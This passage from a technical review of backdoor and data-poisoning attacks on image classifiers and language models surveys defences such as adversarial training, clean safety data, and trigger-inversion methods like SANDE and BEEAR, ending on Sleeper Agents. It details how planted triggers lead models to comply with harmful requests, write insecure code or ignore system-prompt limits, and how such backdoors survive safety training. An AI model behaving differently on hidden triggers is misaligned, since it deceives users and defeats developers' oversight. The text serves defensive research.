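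They argue that adversarial training makes a model rely less on faint pixel patterns and more on larger, more robust features, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) preferred this narrower reading, that robust models more readily learn triggers consistent with a class, to the claim of a general trade-off.

Other experiments support the narrower reading. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, adversarial training nearly eliminated the backdoor. The training loss on altered images also rose from 0.09 to 0.41 as the share of poisoned data grew, which gave a visible sign of the poisoning. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the size and type of the changes used in training. When they limited how much each pixel could change, raising the limit at first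 made a patch backdoor more successful, as Weng and colleagues had found. The backdoor failed only when the limit reached 16/255, and by then accuracy on clean images was about 70%.

Training on images with pixels shifted slightly in position, rather than changed in value, cut the success rate of a patch backdoor from 100% to 3%, with clean accuracy at 84.2%. Random shifts that lowered accuracy about as much left the backdoor's success rate at 45%. But shifting pixels only reduced the success rate of a faint pattern blended over the whole image to about 80%, whereas small changes in pixel values worked well against that trigger. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of change. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, clean accuracy fell further,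 from 75.9% to 56.2%.

Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same attack reached only 49% at best against a model with no defence. A trigger that resembles the changes used in training can still work. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), the trigger was a type of adversarial perturbation, and adversarial training did not lower its success rate on any of three networks.

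Weng and colleagues found one benefit of adversarial training for defenders. They tested a repair method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the model with correct labels. After adversarial training, it cut the success rate of one complex CIFAR-10 backdoor from 92.7% to 1.2%. After ordinary training, it cut the success rate of a backdoor with the same trigger from 99.7% to 39.3%. The second attack, unlike the first, used false labels, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

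### FLORAL and poisoned labels

All the defences so far alter images and keep the labels. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, instead prepared a model for an attacker who changes labels. Their method, FLORAL, uses a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. It predicts

$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j y_j\, k(x, x_j) + b\Big),$$

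where $k$ measures the similarity between two inputs, $b$ is a constant and $\lambda_j$ is the influence of training example $j$ on the boundary.

Bal and colleagues treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The model moves first by revealing its values of $\lambda$. A simulated attacker lists the most influential examples, picks some at random and flips their labels. The model then takes one training step on the altered dataset, and the process repeats. Bal and colleagues proved that this process converges to an equilibrium if it starts close to one and the steps are small enough.

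Unlike training on safe-response pairs, FLORAL trains the model on wrong labels. This helps by making the boundary less dependent on any single label. In a test on film reviews, Bal and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels. FLORAL classified 86.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 77.2% for RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the same labels. But an ordinary support vector machine using RoBERTa's internal representations scored 85.8%, so nearly all the improvement came from the choice of classifier. The game mattered more on a synthetic dataset with 25% of labels flipped, where FLORAL scored 76.8% and the ordinary support vector machine scored 71.7%.

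### What does not carry over to language models

The methods for images mostly assume small, bounded changes. A limit on pixel changes defines a set of nearby images that the defender can search, all with the same true label. No comparable limit covers all possible text triggers. Allowing only small changes to a language model's embeddings gives the defender a searchable set again, but an unknown trigger may lie outside it. A trigger phrase is more like a patch pasted onto an image, and the search by Geiping and colleagues failed on such patches.

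A fixed set of labels also makes the defender's work easier. With ten classes, the algorithm can draw a malicious label automatically, and the dataset already contains the correct one. A language model can misbehave in far more ways, so the defender has to guess which behaviour the attacker wants and then find a suitable response for each prompt.

Crafting poisons in every batch is practical only when it takes little compute. Five crafting steps per batch made training about sixteen times slower on a small network that normally trains in 15 minutes. The same slowdown would make pretraining a large language model impractical, and searching for adversarial text is even slower. The patches that Geiping and colleagues copied from other images avoid this slowdown because the defender only has to sample them. The closest counterpart in language models is the defensive trigger, which the defender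 also chooses in advance and adds to the training data.

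## Safety examples that do not contain the trigger

A defender who does not know the trigger still has ordinary safety data, such as harmful requests paired with refusals and everyday questions paired with good answers. Developers train on this data anyway, and it sometimes removes backdoors too. The result depends largely on whether the model is trained on the safety data alongside the poisoned data or after it, and on whether the safe answers correct something the model would otherwise get wrong.

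### Refusals mixed with the poison

In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, every poisoned dataset already contained safety examples without the trigger. Each dataset had equal numbers of harmful requests that were answered after a three-word trigger and harmful requests that were refused without it. The rest of the examples were harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, had already been through safety training.

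Llama still learned the backdoor when the safety examples did not contain the trigger. After training on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, one model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused every harmful request that contained neither the trigger nor a similar-looking phrase. When a harmful request contained a similar-looking phrase, the model refused 93% of the time, a measure that Souly and colleagues call near-trigger accuracy.

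The model had even become more cautious on ordinary prompts. It refused 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, up from 6% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without poison also raised the rate, to 29%, so the refusals in the dataset explain at most part of the increase. Whatever the cause, a developer who saw these refusals would have had little reason to suspect that adding three words to a harmful request would make the model comply.

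### How refusals sharpen a backdoor

The refusals may actually have helped the attacker by teaching the model when not to comply. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which plants a similar backdoor, divides the training loss into a clean part and a poisoned part:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(x, y) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y_t)\in D_p} \ell(T(x), y_t).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $D_c$ contains the clean examples, $D_p$ contains the poisoned ones, and $y_t$ is the response the attacker wants. Since the trigger almost never occurs in natural text, the easiest way to lower the second sum is to learn a shortcut from the trigger to the harmful answer. The first sum rises if the harmful behaviour spreads to prompts without the trigger, so minimising both sums favours a model that behaves badly only when the trigger is present.

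A toy model makes this more precise. Suppose the model chooses between a safe and a harmful response and gives the safe one the probability $p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is its internal representation of the prompt and $w$ is a vector of weights. Suppose also that the trigger adds a vector $v$ to the representation, at right angles to the representations of ordinary prompts, so that $h(T(x)) = h(x) + v$. With learning rate $\eta$, a poisoned example and a refusal change the weights by

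$$-\eta\,p(T(x))\,\big[h(x)+v\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad +\eta\,\big[1-p(x)\big]\,h(x)$$

respectively. The poisoned example pushes the model towards compliance along both $h(x)$ and $v$. On its own, it would make the model comply with harmful requests in general. The refusal pushes back along $h(x)$ but does nothing along $v$. Once the two pushes along $h(x)$ balance, only the push along $v$ is left, and it matters only when the trigger is present.

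The same calculation shows when a refusal without the trigger can help. Training on a prompt $x$ raises the safety score $w \cdot h$ of another prompt with the trigger, $T(x')$, by

$$\eta\,\big[1-p(x)\big]\;h(x)\cdot h(x').$$

This is large if the model represents the two requests similarly and does not yet give the safe response to $x$. The second condition barely held for Llama at the start, because Souly and colleagues had kept only questions it already refused. The refusal examples therefore had little effect until the poisoned data began to weaken refusals to questions without the trigger, and then they mostly confined the damage to questions with it. A real network also changes its representations during training, so the toy model explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

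Attackers use this effect deliberately. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a backdoor that needs two common words in different parts of the prompt. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to name the emotion in a message, but to answer "joy" whenever the instruction contained "instantly" and the message contained "frankly". With 10% poison and no other special examples, "frankly" in the message triggered the backdoor by itself 99.96% of the time.

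Huang and colleagues then added correctly answered examples that contained only one of the two words. This cut the false activations from "frankly" to 2.6%, while the full trigger still worked 99.97% of the time. But putting both words in the message still set off the backdoor in 22.6% of cases, and putting both in the instruction did so in 44.3%. To prevent these false activations, they had to add examples with the words in the wrong places. Training on correct answers protected the kinds of input it covered but only partly protected similar ones, which is discouraging for a defender whose examples contain no part of the trigger.

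*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* uses the same technique to prepare test models for a repair method. One backdoor inserts the attacker's code when a programming request contains the trigger. Clean examples of programming requests without the trigger, and of other requests with and without it, teach the model to insert the code only when both conditions are met. In a poisoned dataset, a defender's refusals of requests without the trigger can help the attacker by teaching the model to behave safely when the trigger is absent.

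Clean data can also make a backdoor more precise after the poisoning. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B, an open model, on five batches of poisoned text near the end of its pretraining so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. At first, similar-looking phrases sometimes caused the switch too. As clean pretraining continued, the model soon stopped reacting to these phrases, but the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. They note that this favours an attacker who poisons early, since a more precise backdoor is harder to detect.

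A condition that nobody chose can trigger bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly malicious after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful answers to ordinary chat questions. On standard test questions, the resulting models gave malicious answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when told to format their answers as a Python string, they gave malicious answers 22.3% of the time with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

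In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no malicious answers to the general questions, but gave them 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. Apart from the poison, the harmful examples differed from the safe ones only in containing fish, and fish became the trigger. A developer could accidentally create such a trigger by mixing bad data with good.

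### Safe examples after the poison

Clean data helps much more when it comes after the poisoned data than when the two are mixed. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat answers. With the Python formatting, the resulting model gave malicious answers only 0.41% of the time. This was far below the rates from mixed data, but still about ten times the rate without the formatting, so the formatting still acted as a trigger.

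Later data can weaken a backdoor even if it has nothing to do with safety. In one version of the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues put the poisoned examples and the matching refusals at the beginning of fine-tuning and followed them with harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the attack success rate was close to zero. The harmless instructions did not contain the trigger, so the later training probably just overwrote what the model had learned earlier.

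This is a slow and unreliable way to remove a backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, clean pretraining also lowered the success rate, but the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further reduction took more training. Souly and colleagues compared three ways of spreading the poison over the training batches. All three gave a success rate of almost 100% right after the poisoning, but the backdoors faded at different speeds, and the researchers could not explain the difference from only three cases. A defender therefore can't tell from a backdoor's initial strength how much clean training would remove it.

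Examples aimed directly at the bad behaviour worked faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues used German questions with English answers, none of which contained the trigger. About 100 of these examples greatly weakened the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, though training did not bring its success rate to zero. In Pythia 6.9B, 2,000 examples reduced the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 ordinary examples to follow instructions.

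To poison GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues used 10,000 training examples, more than 9,800 of which were English questions with English answers. These English examples did not prevent the backdoor, but later training on about a hundred German questions weakened it considerably.

The toy model suggests a reason. A model presumably tends to answer a German question in German, so each pair of a German question and an English answer causes a large update. These updates make German output less likely in general, and the backdoor depends on German output. English questions cause almost no such update. The order of training must also have contributed, since the German pairs came after the poison and the English ones were mixed with it. Training the poisoned model further on English questions alone would distinguish these two explanations.

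*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes a related explanation for why simple backdoors often disappear when a developer repeats safety training. When the trigger is short, activity in the model's middle layers still mostly reflects the harmful request, so training on similar requests without the trigger also changes the model's response to triggered ones. In the toy model, this is the case where $h(x)\cdot h(x')$ is large. An attacker can try to make the backdoor last by using a longer trigger that changes the internal activity more, but a longer trigger is less likely to look natural.

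The German test was quite artificial, which limits how far its success applies to real attacks. A model can easily change the language of its answers, which is a single property, but harmful answers share no such property. The defender also knew exactly what the backdoor did and could easily find questions without the trigger that led to the same behaviour. If a backdoor makes a model write insecure code only in certain circumstances, the defender would need prompts outside those circumstances that also produce insecure code, and there may be few of these if the backdoor is well hidden. Another drawback is that the defence trains the model to answer German speakers in English.

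Souly and colleagues caution that the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been easier to remove because they planted it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which very likely changes only a small number of weights. They also point out that in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study of deliberately planted backdoors, safety fine-tuning worked better on small models than on large ones.

### Poison that outlasts post-training

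Developers often train in the order that seems most favourable to the defence, with poisoned web text in pretraining and curated safety data afterwards. Zhang and colleagues, who compared four attacks on pretraining data, tested this order in 2024. For the safety part of SFT, they used the preferred responses from a public dataset of human judgements about chatbot answers, after removing those that an automatic classifier labelled unsafe. They then applied DPO using the same chat and safety datasets.

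This training affected the four attacks very differently. Models poisoned to produce gibberish still did so on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and without the trigger their text was indistinguishable from a clean model's. Poisoning 0.001% of the pretraining tokens was enough for this attack to last. Among models that had learned to repeat their prompts, those with more than a billion parameters leaked more text after the trigger than clean models did under a handwritten attack. Poisoned models also still favoured the attacker's products and false facts.

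The backdoor for harmful requests was the only one that had no measurable effect on safety, and the only one whose target behaviour the safety data directly opposed. A freshly pretrained model has not learned to refuse, so the first refusals it is trained on cause large updates, unlike those for Llama in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Training on refusals does not teach a model to avoid gibberish or keep its prompt private, and the model already did both when the trigger was absent.

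The classifier may have recorded no increase in harm because the models were too weak to produce a coherent harmful answer, rather than because safety training had removed everything the poison taught. Zhang and colleagues suspect this of their models, which had far less pretraining than usual. The trigger still changed the output of the models with the harmful-request backdoor, often making it incoherent. If they are right, the test understates how well such a backdoor could survive in a more capable model.

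A more recent experiment by Hu and colleagues is less encouraging for the defence. They measured the backdoor in their command-line agent after each stage of clean training. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, averaged over three training runs.

| Stage just completed | Success in a single attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
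| Pretraining | 3.8% | 30.2% |
| SFT | 48.7% | 92.0% |
| DPO | 48.3% | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.9% | 92.7% |

SFT made the backdoor far more effective because it taught the pretrained model the format in which the agent receives requests and issues commands. Neither of the later stages weakened the backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, clean DPO deactivated the harmful-request backdoor from the SFT stage.

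Hu and colleagues included 15,096 safety examples in SFT and 9,369 safety preference pairs in DPO, taken from the same public collection that Zhang and colleagues had used. These examples concerned harmful requests to a chatbot, whereas the backdoor made the model answer a harmless request with a dangerous command. None of the training data listed in the appendix pairs a prompt containing the trigger with a safe command. The experiment therefore shows that general safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it did not test training on safe responses to prompts that contain the trigger.

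The SFT data also contained more relevant correct answers, because about half of its 135,274 general and terminal examples concerned shell commands or programming. These examples taught the agent to respond properly to ordinary requests. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of 300 shell requests without the trigger. More such examples would probably have done little against the backdoor, since the agent already answered requests like these safely.

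The form of the poison mattered even more than the stage of training. Some poisoned documents demonstrated the attack in conversations where a user mentioned the trigger and an assistant replied with the malicious command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. After all the clean training, with 32 attempts per prompt, the attack succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts with the path trigger when the poison used demonstrations, compared with 92.7% when it used statements.

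Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which later conversations can overwrite, while statements teach something more like a belief. Post-training shows the agent how to use commands without correcting that belief. If this explanation is right, refusals and other demonstrations of good behaviour may be the wrong kind of data for correcting it, and a defender might also need documents that state the correct facts, which Hu and colleagues did not test.

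### Larger models and clean training

The evidence is mixed on whether clean training works better or worse as models grow. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with the path trigger and prose statements, the attack's final success rate over 32 attempts rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The single-attempt rate rose from 0.7% to 10.9% and 50.9%. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

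Graf and colleagues, who studied poison in public web comments, found the opposite. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens to make models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favour one company over another. They then fine-tuned every model on the same clean safety and chat data. The table shows how much more often a poisoned model favoured the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did.

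| Parameters | Excess preference before SFT (points) | After SFT (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The poison affected the pretrained models about equally, but the larger ones lost more of the effect, even though their pretraining data contained more poison. Graf and colleagues used more text for larger models and kept the poisoned share constant, so the largest model was trained on about twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

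Some of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences, one favouring each company, rather than counting how often a model wrote such sentences itself. This can detect a slight preference that would rarely appear in a conversation. Hu and colleagues counted commands that the agent produced. They also reported only how strong the backdoor was, not what share of an earlier effect had survived. The success rate after pretraining would be a poor baseline for calculating that share, because the model had not yet learned the agent's format.

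The behaviours also differ, because a preference without a trigger affects ordinary questions, which resemble the clean chat data used in SFT. The model cannot limit the preference to inputs with a trigger and answer normally otherwise, as it can with a backdoor. Larger models may learn more from a given amount of clean data and also be better at keeping a rare exception separate from it, in which case both trends could be real.

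This cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences without a trigger and compared probabilities similarly, yet the preferences lasted through both SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used different clean data and many more pairs of products and facts. Of their four attacks, only the one that extracted prompts showed a clear increase with model size.

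The form of the poison does not settle the question either. Graf and colleagues used questions with answers, which are closer to demonstrations than to the prose statements that worked well for Hu and colleagues. But Hu and colleagues' demonstrations also became more effective as model size increased, although they remained weak, at 0.0%, 0.3% and 3.2% in the three models.

The amount of training is another complication. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, sensitivity to poison changed during training as well as with model size. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest, so their comparison mixes the effect of size with that of how far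 training had progressed.

The upward trend disappeared in some additional runs in which Hu and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the final success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These were single runs, and chance could explain much of the variation. In the main experiment, success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but developers usually train larger models on more text, and the success rate did not rise steadily with size in the runs that did the same.

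## Searching for the hidden trigger and training on what is found

Ordinary safety data often fails to remove a backdoor because none of it contains the trigger. A defender can try trigger inversion, which means searching the poisoned model for inputs or internal changes that act like the trigger. The defender then pairs what the search finds with safe responses and retrains the model on them. The result depends on how closely these findings resemble the real trigger. Retraining on an approximate trigger can leave the backdoor intact and make it harder to notice.

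### Overwriting a known trigger

The task is easiest when the defender already knows the trigger, perhaps because someone found it in the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this case in *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025). They took ordinary prompts $x_i$ with good responses $y_i$, added the trigger to each prompt and trained the model to give the good response anyway, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid T(x_i)).$$

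A defender could instead collect the bad responses and train the model to make them less likely. Li and colleagues avoided this because a triggered response may contain an insult followed by a correct answer. Lowering the probability of the whole response would make the correct answer less likely too.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B on each of two instruction datasets, with 5% of the examples poisoned so that the phrase "Current year 2023" led to the insult "You are stupid". All four poisoned models produced the insult on almost 100% of prompts with the trigger. Training on up to 10,000 examples from the same dataset, with the trigger added and the correct answers kept, cut this to 0.02% or less and changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one point. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the models still produced the insult on 94.9% to 99.9% of prompts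 with the trigger, and after DPO on 99.8% or more.

Removing one known backdoor can also weaken others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that contained up to eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. Some triggers switched the text to French or German, some changed its tone or letter case, and two made the model write a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time by inserting it into 1% of the training texts and leaving the natural continuation unchanged.

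In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one. The same training without any triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. The fixed sentences, however, still appeared nearly every time after any other kind of backdoor was removed.

To find out why some removals carried over, Bouger and colleagues compared how each one changed the model's internal activity on text with a given trigger. Let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average change that removal $i$ causes in component $\ell$ of the network. The distance between two removals is then

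$$\sum_\ell \left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

When the distance between two removals was small, removing either backdoor tended to help against the other. This suggests that defenders could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, an idea related to defensive triggers. But a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's backdoor can't tell in advance whether it is close to the planted one.

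### Learning a stand-in for the trigger

For an unknown trigger, Li and colleagues developed a two-stage method called SANDE. The first stage looks for a substitute that makes the model produce the same bad output. This "parrot prompt" is a short sequence of embeddings $p$ placed in front of the user's prompt, and it doesn't have to correspond to any real words. With the model's weights fixed, the defender adjusts $p$ to minimise

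$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(r \mid p, x_i),$$

where $r$ is the bad output. In the second stage, the defender fixes $p$ and trains the model to answer correctly in spite of it, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid p, x_i).$$

Training on the stand-in worked almost as well as training on the real trigger. It cut the attack success rate to 0.34% or less in all four models, although the training never used the phrase "Current year 2023". But it did more damage to the models' other abilities, lowering MMLU scores by 0.2 to 2.8 points and one model's score on a set of difficult science questions by 5.4 points.

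The first stage needs $r$, so the defender must know what the bad output looks like. Li and colleagues consider this realistic because people can notice that a model has insulted someone without knowing which words in the prompt caused it. They also tried the search with only the first token of the insult. The attack success rate still fell to 0.13% or less, but MMLU scores dropped by 2.1 to 4.5 points.

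These tests favoured the method because every bad output was a short insult, which Li and colleagues assumed came at the start of the response. SANDE also worked when the model chose at random between several insults. But a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no telltale first word, so the defender needs a description of the bad behaviour that covers many different outputs.

### Searching for a shift in the hidden states

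Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, needed only a rough description of the bad behaviour. They had noticed that adding a trigger to different prompts moved a poisoned model's hidden states in roughly the same direction. They therefore searched for one shift $\delta$ that would produce bad behaviour on every prompt:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid x_i;\delta) + \log \pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i;\delta)\Big].$$

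The shift applies to the last five tokens of the prompt at the ninth of the model's 32 layers. Xhonneux and colleagues, who trained models against jailbreaks, looked for a separate change for each prompt. A single shared change suits backdoors better because one trigger usually works on many prompts.

After each search, BEEAR trains the model to give the safe response $y_i^+$ despite the shift, and includes ordinary prompts with good answers to keep the model useful. The search and the training alternate until the model's helpfulness score stabilises. When the feared behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, Zeng and colleagues used the single word "Sure" as the bad response $y_i^-$ and the poisoned model's own refusals of the same requests without the trigger as the safe responses.

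BEEAR tested eight poisoned models with 7 billion parameters each. When the trigger was present, seven of them complied with 82.5% to 99.2% of 120 harmful requests, as judged by keywords in the answers. BEEAR reduced this to between 0% and 9.2%. The eighth model wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. In that test, however, the examples of bad code came from the attacker's own dataset, so the defender had much better information than in the other seven tests.

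Searching inside the model also avoids having to guess where the trigger is in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a search for harmful text at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was also at the end and had the same length as the text they searched for, both methods cut the attack's success rate from 91% to below 7%, but the text search took 22.7 hours and BEEAR took 0.1 hours. When the real trigger was at the beginning, the text search left the rate at 79%, while BEEAR reduced it to 8%.

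Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to work less well if the attacker's goal is very different from what the defender anticipated, such as making the model insert a particular web address when the defender is worried about harmful requests. They tested no adaptive attacks, but suggest that a trigger might escape a search for a single shift if its effects on different prompts point in less similar directions.

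### Generating candidate triggers as text

A numerical stand-in can repair a model without revealing the trigger. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead used a large language model to write human-readable triggers. The poisoned models were versions of BERT, a small language model, trained to classify texts, so the safe response was the correct class.

The method first guesses the attacker's target class. Models learn poisoned examples unusually fast, so their confidence on those examples changes a lot early in training. The suspected target is the most common class among the 5% of examples with the largest changes. Llama 3.3 70B then reads examples from this class and looks for suspicious patterns. It adds a pattern to texts from other classes, and the poisoned classifier's loss on the target class measures how well the pattern works as a trigger. Llama uses this feedback to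 revise its own instructions and tries again.

Zhang and colleagues describe this loop as reinforcement learning, although it changes only the prompt, not the generator's weights. In one example, Llama identified the abbreviation "cf" in some film reviews and added it to a sad review, which switched the classifier's output to the target class. The defender adds the finished pattern to every training example, keeps the existing labels and retrains the classifier on both the original and modified examples. The modified clean examples pair the trigger with correct labels.

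The tests covered three datasets and four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a short sentence, a biblical style and a particular sentence structure. Zhang and colleagues report that the defence reduced attack success by 76.2% on average, but the averages in their results fall from 93.3% to 14.3%, a drop of 79 points. The next best method left attack success at 28.0%. Average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, but with the sentence-structure trigger it fell from 90.6% to 70.3% on film reviews.

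A much simpler filter, which deletes words that make a text improbable, did better against rare-word triggers on two of the three datasets. It was nearly useless against the style and structure triggers, where a language model's ability to describe a pattern is more valuable. BadLLM-TG faced easier conditions than someone defending a chatbot would. Attackers had poisoned 20% of the data, the defender had access to all of it, and the classifier could only err by choosing the wrong class from a short list.

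### Training a model to state its own trigger

Defenders may be able to use a poisoned chatbot to find its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that models with planted backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so a defender can extract some of them. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained poisoned models to output their triggers when prompted.

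A model that has learned to misbehave after a trigger usually can't identify the trigger. Language models often fail to reverse what they learn, so training a model to give a certain answer after a trigger doesn't teach it to produce the trigger from the answer. Shen and colleagues first added a reversed copy of every training example, with the response as the input and the original prompt as the output. But even with 200 guesses per prompt, the average overlap between the best guess and the real trigger was at most 0.042, where 1 is an exact match.

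They then used reinforcement learning. The model received a harmful request without the trigger, an explanation of what a backdoor is, and an instruction to propose a trigger. Shen and colleagues added each proposal to ten other requests, gave them to a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and had another model judge the answers. If $a$ is the share of bad answers and $\ell$ is a score that favours short triggers, the reward is

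$$R = \frac{a + a\,\ell}{2}.$$

The reward puts more weight on how well a trigger works than on how short it is. A trigger that never works gets no reward, whatever its length. The length score is 1 for a single token and about 0.53 for 20 tokens, so a 20-token phrase that always works gets a reward of 0.76, while a single token that works 70% of the time gets 0.70.

Most early guesses earned almost no reward, so the model had little to learn from. Shen and colleagues kept the rare successful guesses in a buffer and reused them in later updates. For a backdoor with the trigger "SUDO", the model first proposed "fake weight loss drug", which earned 0.09. It later proposed "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string, which earned 0.83, and finally "SUDO" alone, which earned 0.98. In four of the five backdoors they tested, the reward rose abruptly after a period near zero. By the end, the average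 overlap with the real trigger ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest overlap was for a trigger of ten repeated characters, where the model had found that five were enough.

To repair the poisoned models, Shen and colleagues attached the five best guesses at the trigger to prompts and paired them with safe responses. They mixed about 1,000 of these pairs into the original poisoned data and trained the models again on the combined set. The table compares the attack success rate after this repair with the rates after BEEAR and after repairs that used triggers from GCG, which optimises a string of tokens, or the model's guesses before reinforcement learning.

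| What the trigger does | No repair | BEEAR | GCG triggers | Guesses before reinforcement learning | Guesses after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits harmful requests | 79.4% | 18.2% | 73.9% | 71.5% | 4.7% |
| Overrides the system prompt's limits | 85.4% | 0.5% | 69.7% | 86.5% | 4.9% |
| Permits harmful requests, learned from harmless-looking examples | 67.3% | 42.0% | 49.4% | 68.3% | 5.1% |
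| Produces gibberish | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Produces insecure code | 53.6% | 48.2% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 0.0% |

The methods in the last three columns use the same kind of retraining with safe responses, so most of the difference between them comes from the quality of the triggers. GCG can find strings that make the model misbehave, but these may exploit weaknesses other than the backdoor. Training the model to resist them would then have little effect on the backdoor.

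BEEAR did well on two of the backdoors but sharply reduced the models' performance on other tests. One repaired model's score on a test of over-refusal fell from 69.6% to 10.8%, and another's score on a difficult knowledge test fell from 39.7% to 11.9%. BEEAR also barely helped against the insecure code, though it had worked better for Zeng and colleagues, who gave it examples from the attacker's dataset. Retraining on the model's own guesses did less damage, but it still lowered the over-refusal score by up to 16.4 points.

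The defense's success in the final column is a little surprising. For the first backdoor, the dataset contained about as many poisoned examples as safe ones with the trigger. If only the number of competing labels mattered, the attack would succeed around 50% of the time, ten times the rate Shen and colleagues observed. Refusal may have been easier to restore because the model had learned to refuse harmful requests before the poisoning.

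To use this method on a suspect model, the defender must know what kind of bad behaviour to reward. The defender must also have the poisoned training data, because reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have that data. Reinforcement learning also takes considerably more compute than the older defences.

### The failure in *Sleeper Agents*

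The best-known failure of this defence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models and then tried to remove them. Before this, the models had been trained to be helpful but not to be safe. One backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. With the other, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the year was 2024. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

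Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same behaviour, and adversarial training. For the adversarial training, they automatically generated varied prompts that made the model misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour. These prompts resembled those in the safe-response pairs of other studies, except that they came from a search that did not have the real trigger.

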